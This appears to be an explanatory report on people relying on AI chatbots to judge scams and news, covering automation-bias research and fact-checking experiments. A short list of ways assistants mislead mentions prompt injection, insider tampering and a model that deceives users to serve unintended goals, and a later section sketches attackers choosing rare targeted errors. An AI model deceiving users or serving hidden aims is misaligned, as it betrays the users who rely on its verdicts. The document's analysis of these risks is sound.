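# Relying on AI Assistants to Judge Information: Effects on Resistance to Deception and Manipulation

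## What it means to let an assistant judge for you

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People mostly use them to look things up and get work done, but they also ask them for judgements. For example, someone who gets a text message about an unpaid delivery fee, with a link to a payment page, might paste it into a chatbot and ask whether it looks like a scam. The chatbot answers within seconds, usually with reasons, and the person then either pays the fee or deletes the message. *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, a newsletter from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, recommends doing this and puts the number of such "scam checks" at around 15 million messages a month worldwide.

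Relying on an assistant to judge information could make people harder or easier to deceive. A chatbot's training data covers far more kinds of fraud than most people ever encounter, so its judgment will often be better than theirs. But a person who lets the chatbot decide is also exposed to its mistakes, including any that someone has deliberately caused.

Delegating evaluation means letting an assistant judge whether something is true, safe or good, instead of only using it to find information. For example, a user delegates evaluation by asking a chatbot whether an email really came from their bank, but not by asking it for the bank's phone number. The distinction is less clear when the chatbot gives its sources, because the user can then read them and decide alone, but it often gives none. On the social network X, people reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and Grok, the platform's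 assistant, posts an answer. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted more than 1.5 million English-language requests of this kind to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 queries to Grok from early 2026 and found that only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

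Only a minority of people use chatbots to check claims. In a June 2026 Focaldata survey of 2,326 people in Britain, 12% counted chatbots among their leading tools for checking claims they were unsure of (*Misinformation in the Age of AI*, 2026). Looking things up is much more common. About four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information (Pew Research Center, 2026). Among people who get news from chatbots, though, a third ask them how reliable a source is. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) lists Hong Kong, Turkey and Hungary among the places where this use ranks highly. All three have little press freedom or little trust in the news, and somebody might well want to influence the chatbots' verdicts there.

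### How an assistant can mislead

An error is a wrong answer that nobody intended. Deception is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, and it doesn't require a false statement. Focaldata gives the example of a sentence that puts record food-bank use next to the total pay of charity bosses. Both halves may be accurate, but putting them together suggests a connection. Manipulation is steering someone's beliefs or choices by hidden means or by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. A company manipulates its customers if its shopping assistant always lists the sponsored kettle first and never mentions the sponsorship, even if every fact about the kettle is correct.

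An assistant's answer can mislead for several reasons:

- The assistant is simply mistaken. During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, social media users who turned to a chatbot for verification met more falsehoods, as The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) recounts.
- The company that operates the assistant has an aim it hasn't disclosed, such as selling a sponsor's products or playing down criticism of itself.
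- An insider, for instance an employee with access to the assistant's standing instructions, changes its behaviour without the company's approval.
- An outsider plants content that reaches the assistant. This may be an ordinary web page full of false claims. It may also be a prompt injection, which is text from outside the conversation that an assistant wrongly treats as an instruction.
- The model itself deceives. Training can in principle leave a model with goals its developers didn't intend, and such a model might produce false answers because the user's false belief serves one of those goals.

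An assistant is compromised if its output serves someone other than the user without the user knowing. The cause may be its operator, an insider, an outsider or its own training. An assistant that is merely mistaken is not compromised, but its wrong answers look the same to the user as a compromised assistant's answers.

### Discernment, overreliance and calibration

Researchers look at discernment, the ability to tell true items from false ones, because a person can avoid every hoax by believing nothing. They usually measure it as the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones. A reader who believes 80% of true headlines and 30% of false ones has a gap of 50 percentage points, while a reader who rejects everything has a gap of zero.

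Rejecting true information is a bigger part of the problem than one might expect. In Wack and Warren's sample, 51.4% of Grok's plain verdicts on posts that someone had questioned were "true". They also cite a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news. An assistant that only made its users more suspicious would therefore lead them to reject some truths along with some lies, and their discernment might not improve.

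Overreliance is accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong. In *Show me the evidence*, an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) distinguish this behavior from trust, which is a willingness to rely on a system. People may overrely on a system because they trust it too much, but they may also do so by mistake or to avoid responsibility for the decision. One long-studied cause is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own checking.

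*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance more narrowly, counting only cases where a user starts with the right answer, gets wrong advice and switches. It excludes cases where the user was already wrong and the advice agreed, because the experiment can't show whether the advice made any difference. This is sensible for measuring influence, but it leaves out the person who half believes a hoax, asks a chatbot about it and gets a confirmation. That case is important for studying deception, and the broader definition includes it.

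Calibration means relying on an assistant more where it is reliable and less where it is not. It is easy to confuse with relying on the assistant the right amount overall. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates the difference. Suppose an AI system is right two times in three, and a person follows it two times in three. If the person overrides it exactly when it is wrong, they get every answer right. If they override it only when it is right, they get one answer in three right, even though they follow the system just as often.

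To become calibrated, people need to find out where the assistant fails. This usually takes ground-truth feedback, which means learning the correct answer after a judgement from a source other than the assistant. People get this feedback inconsistently in everyday life. Someone who deletes a genuine delivery notice may discover the mistake when the parcel doesn't arrive, but may never discover that a headline they believed was false.

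### Three measures of resistance

"Resistance to deception" can refer to any of three quantities. Assisted accuracy is the share of items a person judges correctly with the assistant available. Accuracy when the assistant is wrong is the same share, counting only items on which the assistant's output was false or misleading. Unaided accuracy is the share a person judges correctly without the assistant, and it is most informative when measured both before and after a period of AI use.

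A user can do well on one of these measures and very badly on another. Suppose a user copies every answer from an assistant that is right 95% of the time. The user's assisted accuracy is 95%, but their accuracy when the assistant is wrong is zero. Readers can't tell this from the 95%, because all of it comes from the assistant. Experiments in which researchers rig the assistant to be wrong have the reverse problem. The researchers learn a good deal about how people cope with bad advice, but not how often people would get it, so they can't conclude that the assistant does harm overall.

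To learn how relying on an assistant affects people's unaided accuracy, researchers have to test them over time and without the assistant. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a small study that followed 67 people for four weeks. They judged news items more accurately while they had a chatbot, but by the last week they judged new items less accurately without it than they had at the start. A one-off survey can't establish this kind of effect. Focaldata found that chatbot users were no better than social media users at separating facts from unsubstantiated claims, but people who were already bad at this may be more likely to use chatbots.

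Researchers don't report the three measures equally often. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, and thirteen reported overreliance. Raees and Papangelis point out that accuracy doesn't show whether people relied on the advice appropriately. They also think that how reliance develops over time hasn't been studied enough.

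### A worked example

A short formula connects the first two measures:

assisted accuracy = p × A(right) + (1 − p) × A(wrong)

Here p is how often the assistant is right, A(right) is the user's accuracy when the assistant is right, and A(wrong) is the user's accuracy when it is wrong. The benchmark for deciding whether the assistant helped is the user's unaided accuracy, which isn't part of the formula.

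As an invented example, suppose a person working alone judges 60% of items correctly. With a correct assistant they reach 90%, short of 100% because they sometimes reject good advice. With a wrong assistant they fall to 30%, because they usually miss the mistake. If the assistant is right half the time (p = 50%), the formula gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%, the same as working alone. Above that, the assistant helps on average, and at p = 95% the user reaches 87%.

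The break-even point depends on the person. It equals (unaided accuracy − A(wrong)) / (A(right) − A(wrong)). If A(right) and A(wrong) stay the same, an expert who gets 80% right alone benefits only if the assistant is right more than 83% of the time.

The average also barely changes with A(wrong) once the assistant is good. Suppose that after months of correct answers the same user stops checking, and A(wrong) drops from 30% to 10%. They now catch a third as many of the assistant's mistakes as before, but their assisted accuracy at p = 95% only falls from 87% to 86%. Detecting a difference that small would take a study with many participants.

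Outside the laboratory, p is hard to determine. Wack and Warren report a comparison in which three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3, an earlier version of the assistant, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. It isn't clear what the right answer would be for posts like those. Scams have clearer answers, and OpenAI reports that ChatGPT helped people correctly identify the scam in every operation covered by one of its fraud reports. That is encouraging, but the company had already found those operations, and undiscovered scams may be harder to identify.

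### When somebody chooses the errors

So far the example has treated the assistant's mistakes as random. But a deceiver who can control an assistant's answer will choose the question, the wrong answer and perhaps the moment, in order to gain from the mistake. On the items this person controls, the assistant is always wrong and the user's accuracy is 30%, half of what the same user would manage alone, assuming the items are no harder than others.

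Suppose such items make up 2% of the total, and the assistant is still right on 95% of the rest. Out of 1,000 items, with the same invented numbers, the user gets this many right:

| | Items | Right when alone | Right with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | 980 | 588 | 853 |
| Targeted items | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| All items | 1,000 | 600 | 859 |

Average accuracy, shown in the bottom row, is still about 86% with the assistant, compared with 60% without help. For most purposes, that is a good reason to recommend the assistant. But the average would fall back to 60% only if the attacker controlled about 47% of all items, so anyone relying on it to detect an attack would notice only after enormous damage.

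Counting mistakes also treats them as equally harmful. In the table, the assistant prevents 265 ordinary mistakes and adds 6 targeted ones, so the user is worse off overall if a targeted mistake does more than about 44 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Harms can differ by that much. Believing a silly headline does most people no harm, while investment scams take an average of $9,000 from each victim, according to OpenAI's newsletter.

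Real errors can cluster in this way even when it is unclear whether anyone targeted the chatbot. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes tests in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky or fake shops appeared in 4% of Gemini's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 15% of Perplexity's. When an answer included such a shop, the chatbot recommended it 57% of the time and warned against it only 9% of the time. Bad answers were most common for smaller brands and for certain questions, such as which regional websites a brand has. A shopper who mostly asks about famous brands could probably use the same chatbot for months without finding a reason to doubt it.

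## Flight-simulator experiments and the idea of automation bias

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation psychology. The aviation industry and its regulators blamed many accidents on human error, so they handed more and more cockpit work to computers, which planned fuel-efficient routes, monitored the engines and warned of faults. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, began studying whether the computers were also causing errors that people wouldn't otherwise make.

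The flight-simulator experiments tested for two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a driver changes lanes into another car because the blind-spot light stayed off. A commission error is following the aid's advice even though other available evidence shows it is wrong, as when a driver follows the satnav past a no-entry sign.

### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

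Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students complete a simple flight simulation, half with a computer aid and half without. They needed the unaided group for comparison because people miss things on dull monitoring tasks even without a computer aid.

Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA. Each student flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile they watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a waypoint. There were 100 of these events. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who was busy with the joystick could easily miss one.

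Half the students also saw messages in a corner of the screen announcing events and recommending responses. The messages were correct for 88 events, missing for six and wrong for another six. The researchers had told these students that messages could be missing or wrong, and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Anyone who glanced at the gauges before pressing a button could therefore have caught every wrong message.

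Most students didn't check consistently. Those with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The average number of correct responses was as follows (the unaided group's figure for wrong messages comes from subtracting its other scores from its total):

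| | Events | Right with the aid | Right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct message | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| No message | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Wrong message | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. Skitka and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the 1999 paper that the unaided students outperformed the others, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 11 more events when it was right and about 6 fewer when it was wrong. They were right 94% of the time when the aid was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong, which gives an assisted accuracy of 89% in the earlier formula. Whether the aid was worth using depends on which events they missed. The results for the six unannounced events slightly overstate how well both groups did,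 because the researchers counted any button press as noticing the event, even if it was the wrong button.

The students often didn't look at the gauges, even though they underestimated how reliable the aid was. The researchers put the reliability of its announcements and of its instructions at about 94% each. The students' estimates averaged around 82% for both, meaning they believed the aid failed nearly one time in five.

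### Pilots and the false fire alarm

Students in a laboratory have little training and nothing at stake, so professionals might do better. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots who flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics: Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco on displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. While preparing the pilots, the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators would show a real fire.

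Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. So they knew the right procedure and didn't follow it. A pilot has less to lose by shutting down a healthy engine in a simulator, but that can't explain why they acted against their own view of what was safer.

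Perhaps more worrying, Mosier and colleagues found that when the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot who sincerely recalls a second sign of fire has no reason to check more carefully next time. These false memories also mean that researchers can't find out whether people check an aid's output just by asking them.

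### Why people stop checking

One explanation is that people save effort. Checking takes a little time and thought, and an aid that is usually right makes it seem unnecessary. Skitka and colleagues compared this with social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. For example, people clap less loudly in a crowd. People using a computer may treat it as another member of the team. The questionnaires offer some support for this explanation, since students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. However, students with the aid reported working just as hard as students without it and finding the task just as difficult, so if they were saving effort, they didn't notice it.

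Another possibility is that people treat the aid as an authority, deferring to it even when their own instruments disagree because they think it is smarter than they are. If so, people who see the computer's message and the gauge readings side by side should still favour the computer. Skitka tested this by asking 70 students to imagine a cockpit in which the computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show engine 2 failing. The students were told how reliable each source was and chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the story. Their average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), and they mostly chose the more reliable source.

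Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they don't look at the other evidence, rather than because they look and dismiss it. This is good evidence against a general deference to computers, though a written scenario with exact percentages is very different from a cockpit with an alarm flashing. In two more scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, the students still didn't favour the computer, but when one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, they tended to prefer acting. A fire alarm calls for action, so some of the pilots' response may have had little to do with the alarm being automated.

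The last explanation is that people with a lot to do shift their attention from whatever the aid covers to their other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued this in a review of aviation, medical and military studies, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises that review. The explanation fits the simulator, where the joystick task never stopped. But if it were the full explanation, the students with the aid should have done better with the joystick than those without it, and they didn't. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) also found automation bias among people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis in which the advice was hard to verify. They suggest that mental load matters, whether it comes from several tasks or from one difficult check.

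### Accountability, training and a second crew member

Holding pilots accountable had no significant effect in the simulator study, although it should help if people stop checking because they feel less responsible. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did double-check more and make fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported the same pattern among students. But careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this doesn't show that an employer could get the same result by telling staff they will be held accountable.

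Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person would catch what the first one missed. Of their 144 students, 48 flew the simulator alone and 96 flew in pairs, and the pairs did no better than the individuals. Overall, crews missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong instructions. If two people watched independently and each missed 31% of events, both would miss only about 10%. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they couldn't watch the screen all the time, but real co-pilots have other work too.

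The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must check them, and some learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. The last group followed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 64% in the first group. Telling students they must check made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message.

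No kind of training reduced omission errors. This makes some sense, because people can check a message when they get one, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid misses a problem. They would have to keep monitoring everything themselves, which the aid was meant to spare them from doing.

### Evidence from medicine

Doctors also use decision aids, such as programs that suggest a diagnosis or warn about a drug. Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human-computer interaction. According to a summary by Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2026), wrong advice from clinical aids raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who would otherwise get 20% of cases wrong would get about 25% wrong.

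That is much smaller than the effects in the simulator, and individual medical studies vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each gap comes from correct suggestions improving the ratings, so these figures don't isolate the harm from wrong ones.

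Other clinicians have been harder to sway. Küper and colleagues found that 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice overall, and more on correct than incorrect advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations* contrasts this with its own result, in which a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the AI's incorrect recommendations. Lyell and Coiera note that few studies of automation bias reported whether the effect was statistically significant against a control group, which is a weakness in a literature cited this often.

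### From cockpit aids to chatbots

There is some direct evidence of automation bias with chatbots. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used a language model for diagnosis. But the effect sizes from the simulator experiments can't be applied to chatbots. Even for older systems, the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

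Some differences favour the chatbot user. Someone who pastes a suspicious text message into a chatbot has already noticed that something may be wrong and, unlike the participants in the simulator, doesn't have to fly a plane at the same time. Omission errors are more likely when the user asks for something other than a check of the message. If someone asks a chatbot to draft a reply to an email and the chatbot doesn't mention that the sender's address is fake, the user may well assume the email is fine.

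Checking is usually harder for the chatbot user, though. The students only had to glance at a gauge they knew was accurate. A person who wants to know whether an online shop is genuine may have no equally reliable source to check, and may have asked the chatbot for that reason. Lyell and Coiera's finding about advice that is hard to verify suggests that such a person will check less.

It is less clear that this person is biased. By definition, a commission error requires other available evidence that the advice is wrong. If there is none, and the chatbot is right far more often than the user would be alone, following it is sensible even though it will sometimes be wrong. Telling users to trust it less could then make their judgements worse, unless they are also given a way to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

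The cockpit aid displayed a short instruction, and people who saw contrary gauge readings next to it generally gave those readings appropriate weight. A chatbot can also explain the contrary evidence away, for example by telling the user that couriers often use odd-looking web addresses. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists fluent and potentially persuasive language among the reasons to expect more overreliance. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly in clinical reasoning. An explanation might also help the user, since a flawed argument is sometimes easier to spot than a wrong verdict.

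Finally, nobody was trying to benefit from the cockpit aid's mistakes. The researchers spread the failures evenly over the trials and types of event, and the aid failed often enough for the students to learn that it was fallible. An attacker who chooses which errors a chatbot makes can keep them rare and limit them to questions the user can't check.

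## AI verdicts on news headlines

Two experiments tested whether AI verdicts help people tell true claims from false ones. In the first, verdicts from the early 2023 version of ChatGPT didn't help on average and made some judgements worse. In the second, verdicts from newer chatbots improved people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do.

### ChatGPT as a fact-checker in 2023

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 published headlines about US politics. Half were true and half were false, and half favored Democrats and half favored Republicans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it on social media.

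A control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw what ChatGPT had replied when the researchers asked it whether each headline was likely to be true. A third group could click a button to see the same replies, and a fourth saw fact-checks that a person had written. Nobody had set ChatGPT up to mislead anyone, so its mistakes were its own. Its verdicts were as follows:

| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
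|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones. For most true headlines, it replied that the story was possible but that it had no information about the event. This version couldn't search the web, and the true headlines were more recent than the false ones, so many of the events may have happened after its training data ended.

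People who saw ChatGPT's verdict under every headline scored 4.5 percentage points lower on discernment than the control group. That drop could easily be chance, so the safest conclusion is that the verdicts didn't help. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. Because the experiment used equal numbers of true and false headlines, assisted accuracy changed by half as much as discernment, which means about 9 more correct judgements per hundred with the human fact-checks and about 2 fewer with ChatGPT.

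The study didn't compare human and AI fact-checks on equal terms. One of the researchers wrote the human fact-checks, beginning each with a correct verdict of true or false and then adding whether the publisher was trustworthy. The researchers also recruited the human fact-check group a year after the others, at the request of the paper's reviewers, so participants weren't randomly assigned between this group and the control group. Still, an 18-point gain makes it hard to argue that these headlines were too difficult for a fact-check to help.

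### Why 90% wasn't good enough

The human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by 16 points but left belief in false headlines largely unchanged. ChatGPT's 18 correct "false" verdicts also made no significant difference to belief. ChatGPT did best on false headlines, where even a good fact-check did little, and gave a clear, correct verdict on only three of the 20 true headlines, where people could have benefited.

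The AI's other verdicts did harm in two cases. Belief in the four true headlines it labeled false fell by 12.75 points, which lowers average belief across all 20 true headlines by about 2.6 points. Belief in the two false headlines it labeled unsure rose by 9.12 points, which raises average belief across all 20 false headlines by about 0.9 points. Together, these six headlines account for roughly 3.5 of the 4.5 points of lost discernment.

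People understandably doubted headlines that ChatGPT called false, but the effect of its unsure verdicts is harder to explain. Perhaps readers took "it is possible that" as mild support. They may also have noticed that ChatGPT called many headlines false, and concluded that the others were probably accurate. Earlier research that Wack and Warren cite similarly found that when some false headlines carried a warning label, people thought the unlabelled ones were more accurate. But only two false headlines got an unsure verdict, so something particular to those two could also explain the result.

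Of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT rated "unsure", 13 were true. A participant who believed every headline that ChatGPT didn't call false would have judged 34 of the 40 correctly. Participants couldn't have discovered this rule, because nobody told them during the task which headlines were true. The rule would also have failed on a different set of headlines. A hedged verdict reflects the limits of the chatbot's knowledge, and readers have to guess what that implies about the claim.

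ChatGPT's low score on true headlines would matter even more outside the experiment, where most news is true. If 90 of the 100 items in a news feed were true and ChatGPT performed as it did in the experiment, it would correctly call 9 of the 10 false items false. It would also call 18 true items false, so two thirds of its "false" verdicts would be wrong.

### People who chose to see the verdicts

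About half the people who could press a button to see ChatGPT's verdict did so for most headlines, and the other half rarely did. When ChatGPT correctly labeled a headline false, people who had chosen to see the verdict were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who hadn't. They were also more willing to share the headlines they checked, whether true or false.

Participants chose which headlines to check, so this doesn't mean that ChatGPT convinced them of the opposite of what it wrote. Someone who already believes a story may click to have it confirmed, while someone who finds it absurd moves on. The other groups support this explanation. People who were shown the same verdicts without asking for them had no such rise in belief. If clicking had caused the whole difference, discernment in the group with the button should have been around 15 points below the control group's,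 but it was 0.3 points below.

So self-selection probably explains most of the 29 points. Many people also asked for a verdict, got a correct one and believed the false headline anyway. People who use a fact-checker this way won't become much harder to deceive, however accurate it is.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

*@Grok Is This True?* studies people who chose to ask for a verdict. Its February 2026 version counts 1,671,841 fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. (A September revision lowered the count to 1,555,275.) When both bots rated a post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false, so at least one was wrong. In the remaining third, they disagreed less sharply.

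The researchers also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. That last figure is roughly the most one can expect from a bot, so the relevant shortfall is between 6 and 10 points. Even this may overstate the problem, because versions of Grok that the researchers reached through its programming interface, instead of by tagging the bot on X, did about as well as the humans. In the later comparison of 188 posts, described above, Grok-3 came within 1.4 points of the fact-checkers.

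But agreement rates don't show which mistakes the bots make. Community Notes is X's correction system, in which users write notes on misleading posts and other users rate the notes. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that, in the same study, the bots rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. The notes can be wrong, but if they are mostly right, a user who asks a bot about a misleading post has perhaps a one-in-four chance of being told it is true.

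In the study's survey experiment, 1,592 Americans saw AI fact-checks. The fact-checks made their beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checking has in other studies. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports a similar result. Participants who received AI replies tailored to them moved closer to the facts than a control group, and were more likely to say afterwards that they felt better informed.

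### What happens when people know it's Grok

Republican and Democratic participants responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Among people who use the bots on X, Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity, according to Rand, one of the researchers.

Grok and Perplexity both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones, so they don't simply confirm each party's views. Users of both parties were also more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans. A Republican who prefers Grok will therefore still see it rate many Republican posts as inaccurate, and might accept these ratings more readily from Grok than from a professional fact-checker.

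That would be useful as long as Grok is right. But if people are less skeptical of an assistant they associate with their own side, they will also more easily accept its errors and anything its operator wants them to believe. People can also ignore a verdict they dislike and ask another bot. They will often get a different answer, since Grok and Perplexity disagree on nearly half the posts that both have rated.

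### Why the experiments disagree

The most obvious explanation is that the chatbots improved. ChatGPT in early 2023 had no information about recent events, whereas Grok and Perplexity can look things up. If people mostly move toward the verdict they see, more accurate verdicts will make their beliefs more accurate.

Verdicts have also become clearer. ChatGPT was unsure about 15 of the 40 headlines, including most of the true ones. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, Grok rated 40.0% of the posts it answered about as true and 37.9% as false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%. People chose those posts because they doubted them, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Grok does confirm a lot of claims. Professional fact-checkers seldom do, and only 8% of the verdicts in a database covering 39 organisations were "true". Confirming claims may be one of the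 more useful things AI fact-checking does, given how much the human fact-checks helped people with true headlines.

Mixed verdicts are still a problem, because a reader who takes "mixed" to mean "false" will reject many true posts. Wack and Warren had another AI model judge a sample of the posts that received mixed verdicts, and it found 100 of the 167 it could resolve to be accurate.

A company can make its chatbot more decisive without making it more accurate. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on provably false claims. In 2024 the chatbots often declined to answer, but in 2025 they answered every question and were wrong 35% of the time. Some of the caution that people found unhelpful in 2023 was preventing mistakes.

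The choice of headlines probably also matters. DeVerna and colleagues balanced theirs by party and by truth, but the true ones happened to be newer. With older true headlines, ChatGPT might have confirmed more of them and looked much better. Even a newer chatbot could confirm fewer true headlines and look worse if all of them came from that morning's news.

Finally, the studies measure different outcomes. DeVerna and colleagues' measure of discernment averages over all the headlines people saw, including those ChatGPT misjudged or was unsure about. An effect on belief accuracy can depend heavily on which fact-checks the researchers show. If nearly all of them are correct, the result mainly measures how persuasive AI verdicts are, and persuasive verdicts do more damage when they are wrong.

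The quality of the verdicts probably explains most of the disagreement. In the 2023 experiment, which tested both on the same headlines, fact-checks that were clear and always correct produced a large gain, while verdicts that were often neither clear nor correct produced none. The relative effects of accuracy and clarity are less certain. Separating them would require an experiment that shows people equally accurate verdicts, some hedged and some not.

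### How accurate AI fact-checks are now

The results depend heavily on the test. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. Standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra reasoning barely improved scores, and web search improved them only moderately.

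The models' accuracy was low, but they had to choose among PolitiFact's six labels, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". An answer of "Mostly true" counted as wrong if PolitiFact had chosen "True". Telling true from false is easier, and in an earlier study even GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact's claims right on that basis.

The best score rose to 0.90 when the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, however, so a model could do well by finding the right article and copying the label. The result shows that chatbots can pass on a professional fact-check when they have one, but not whether they can judge a claim nobody has checked.

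Newer models do well on fresh news when the question is well formed. In February 2026, researchers gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories. The best systems got around 95% right, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). Average accuracy was about 90% in five of the six regional services but 79% in Hindi, mostly because the chatbots failed to find the Hindi articles and answered from English-language sources. When the chatbots had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

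The same researchers then put a small falsehood, such as a wrong attribution, into some of the questions. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. On the questions with a false premise, Grok 4 got 70% right and GPT-5 only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro spotted 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

This weakness matters for deception because people who have fallen for a hoax tend to ask questions that assume it is true. Someone who believes that a council banned a flag may ask why it did so, and get an explanation, whereas a sceptic would ask whether the ban really happened. The people who most need correcting are therefore the least likely to be corrected. Asking "Is this true?" is much safer because it doesn't assume an answer.

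Images and video from breaking news cause the most visible failures. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models on the claims it was checking, just before publishing its own articles. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok identified a video of a fire near Glasgow's central station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said the same video showed a named street in Tel Aviv and credited it to an Israeli news outlet. Details like these make an answer look well researched, and few users would think to check them.

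Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the 39. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact hadn't used the ordinary ChatGPT app and had supplied links to posts instead of the images themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said that its current website consistently debunked the same claims. These objections are reasonable, but Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when Gemini could already find Full Fact's articles, and a person who asks during the first hour doesn't have that advantage.

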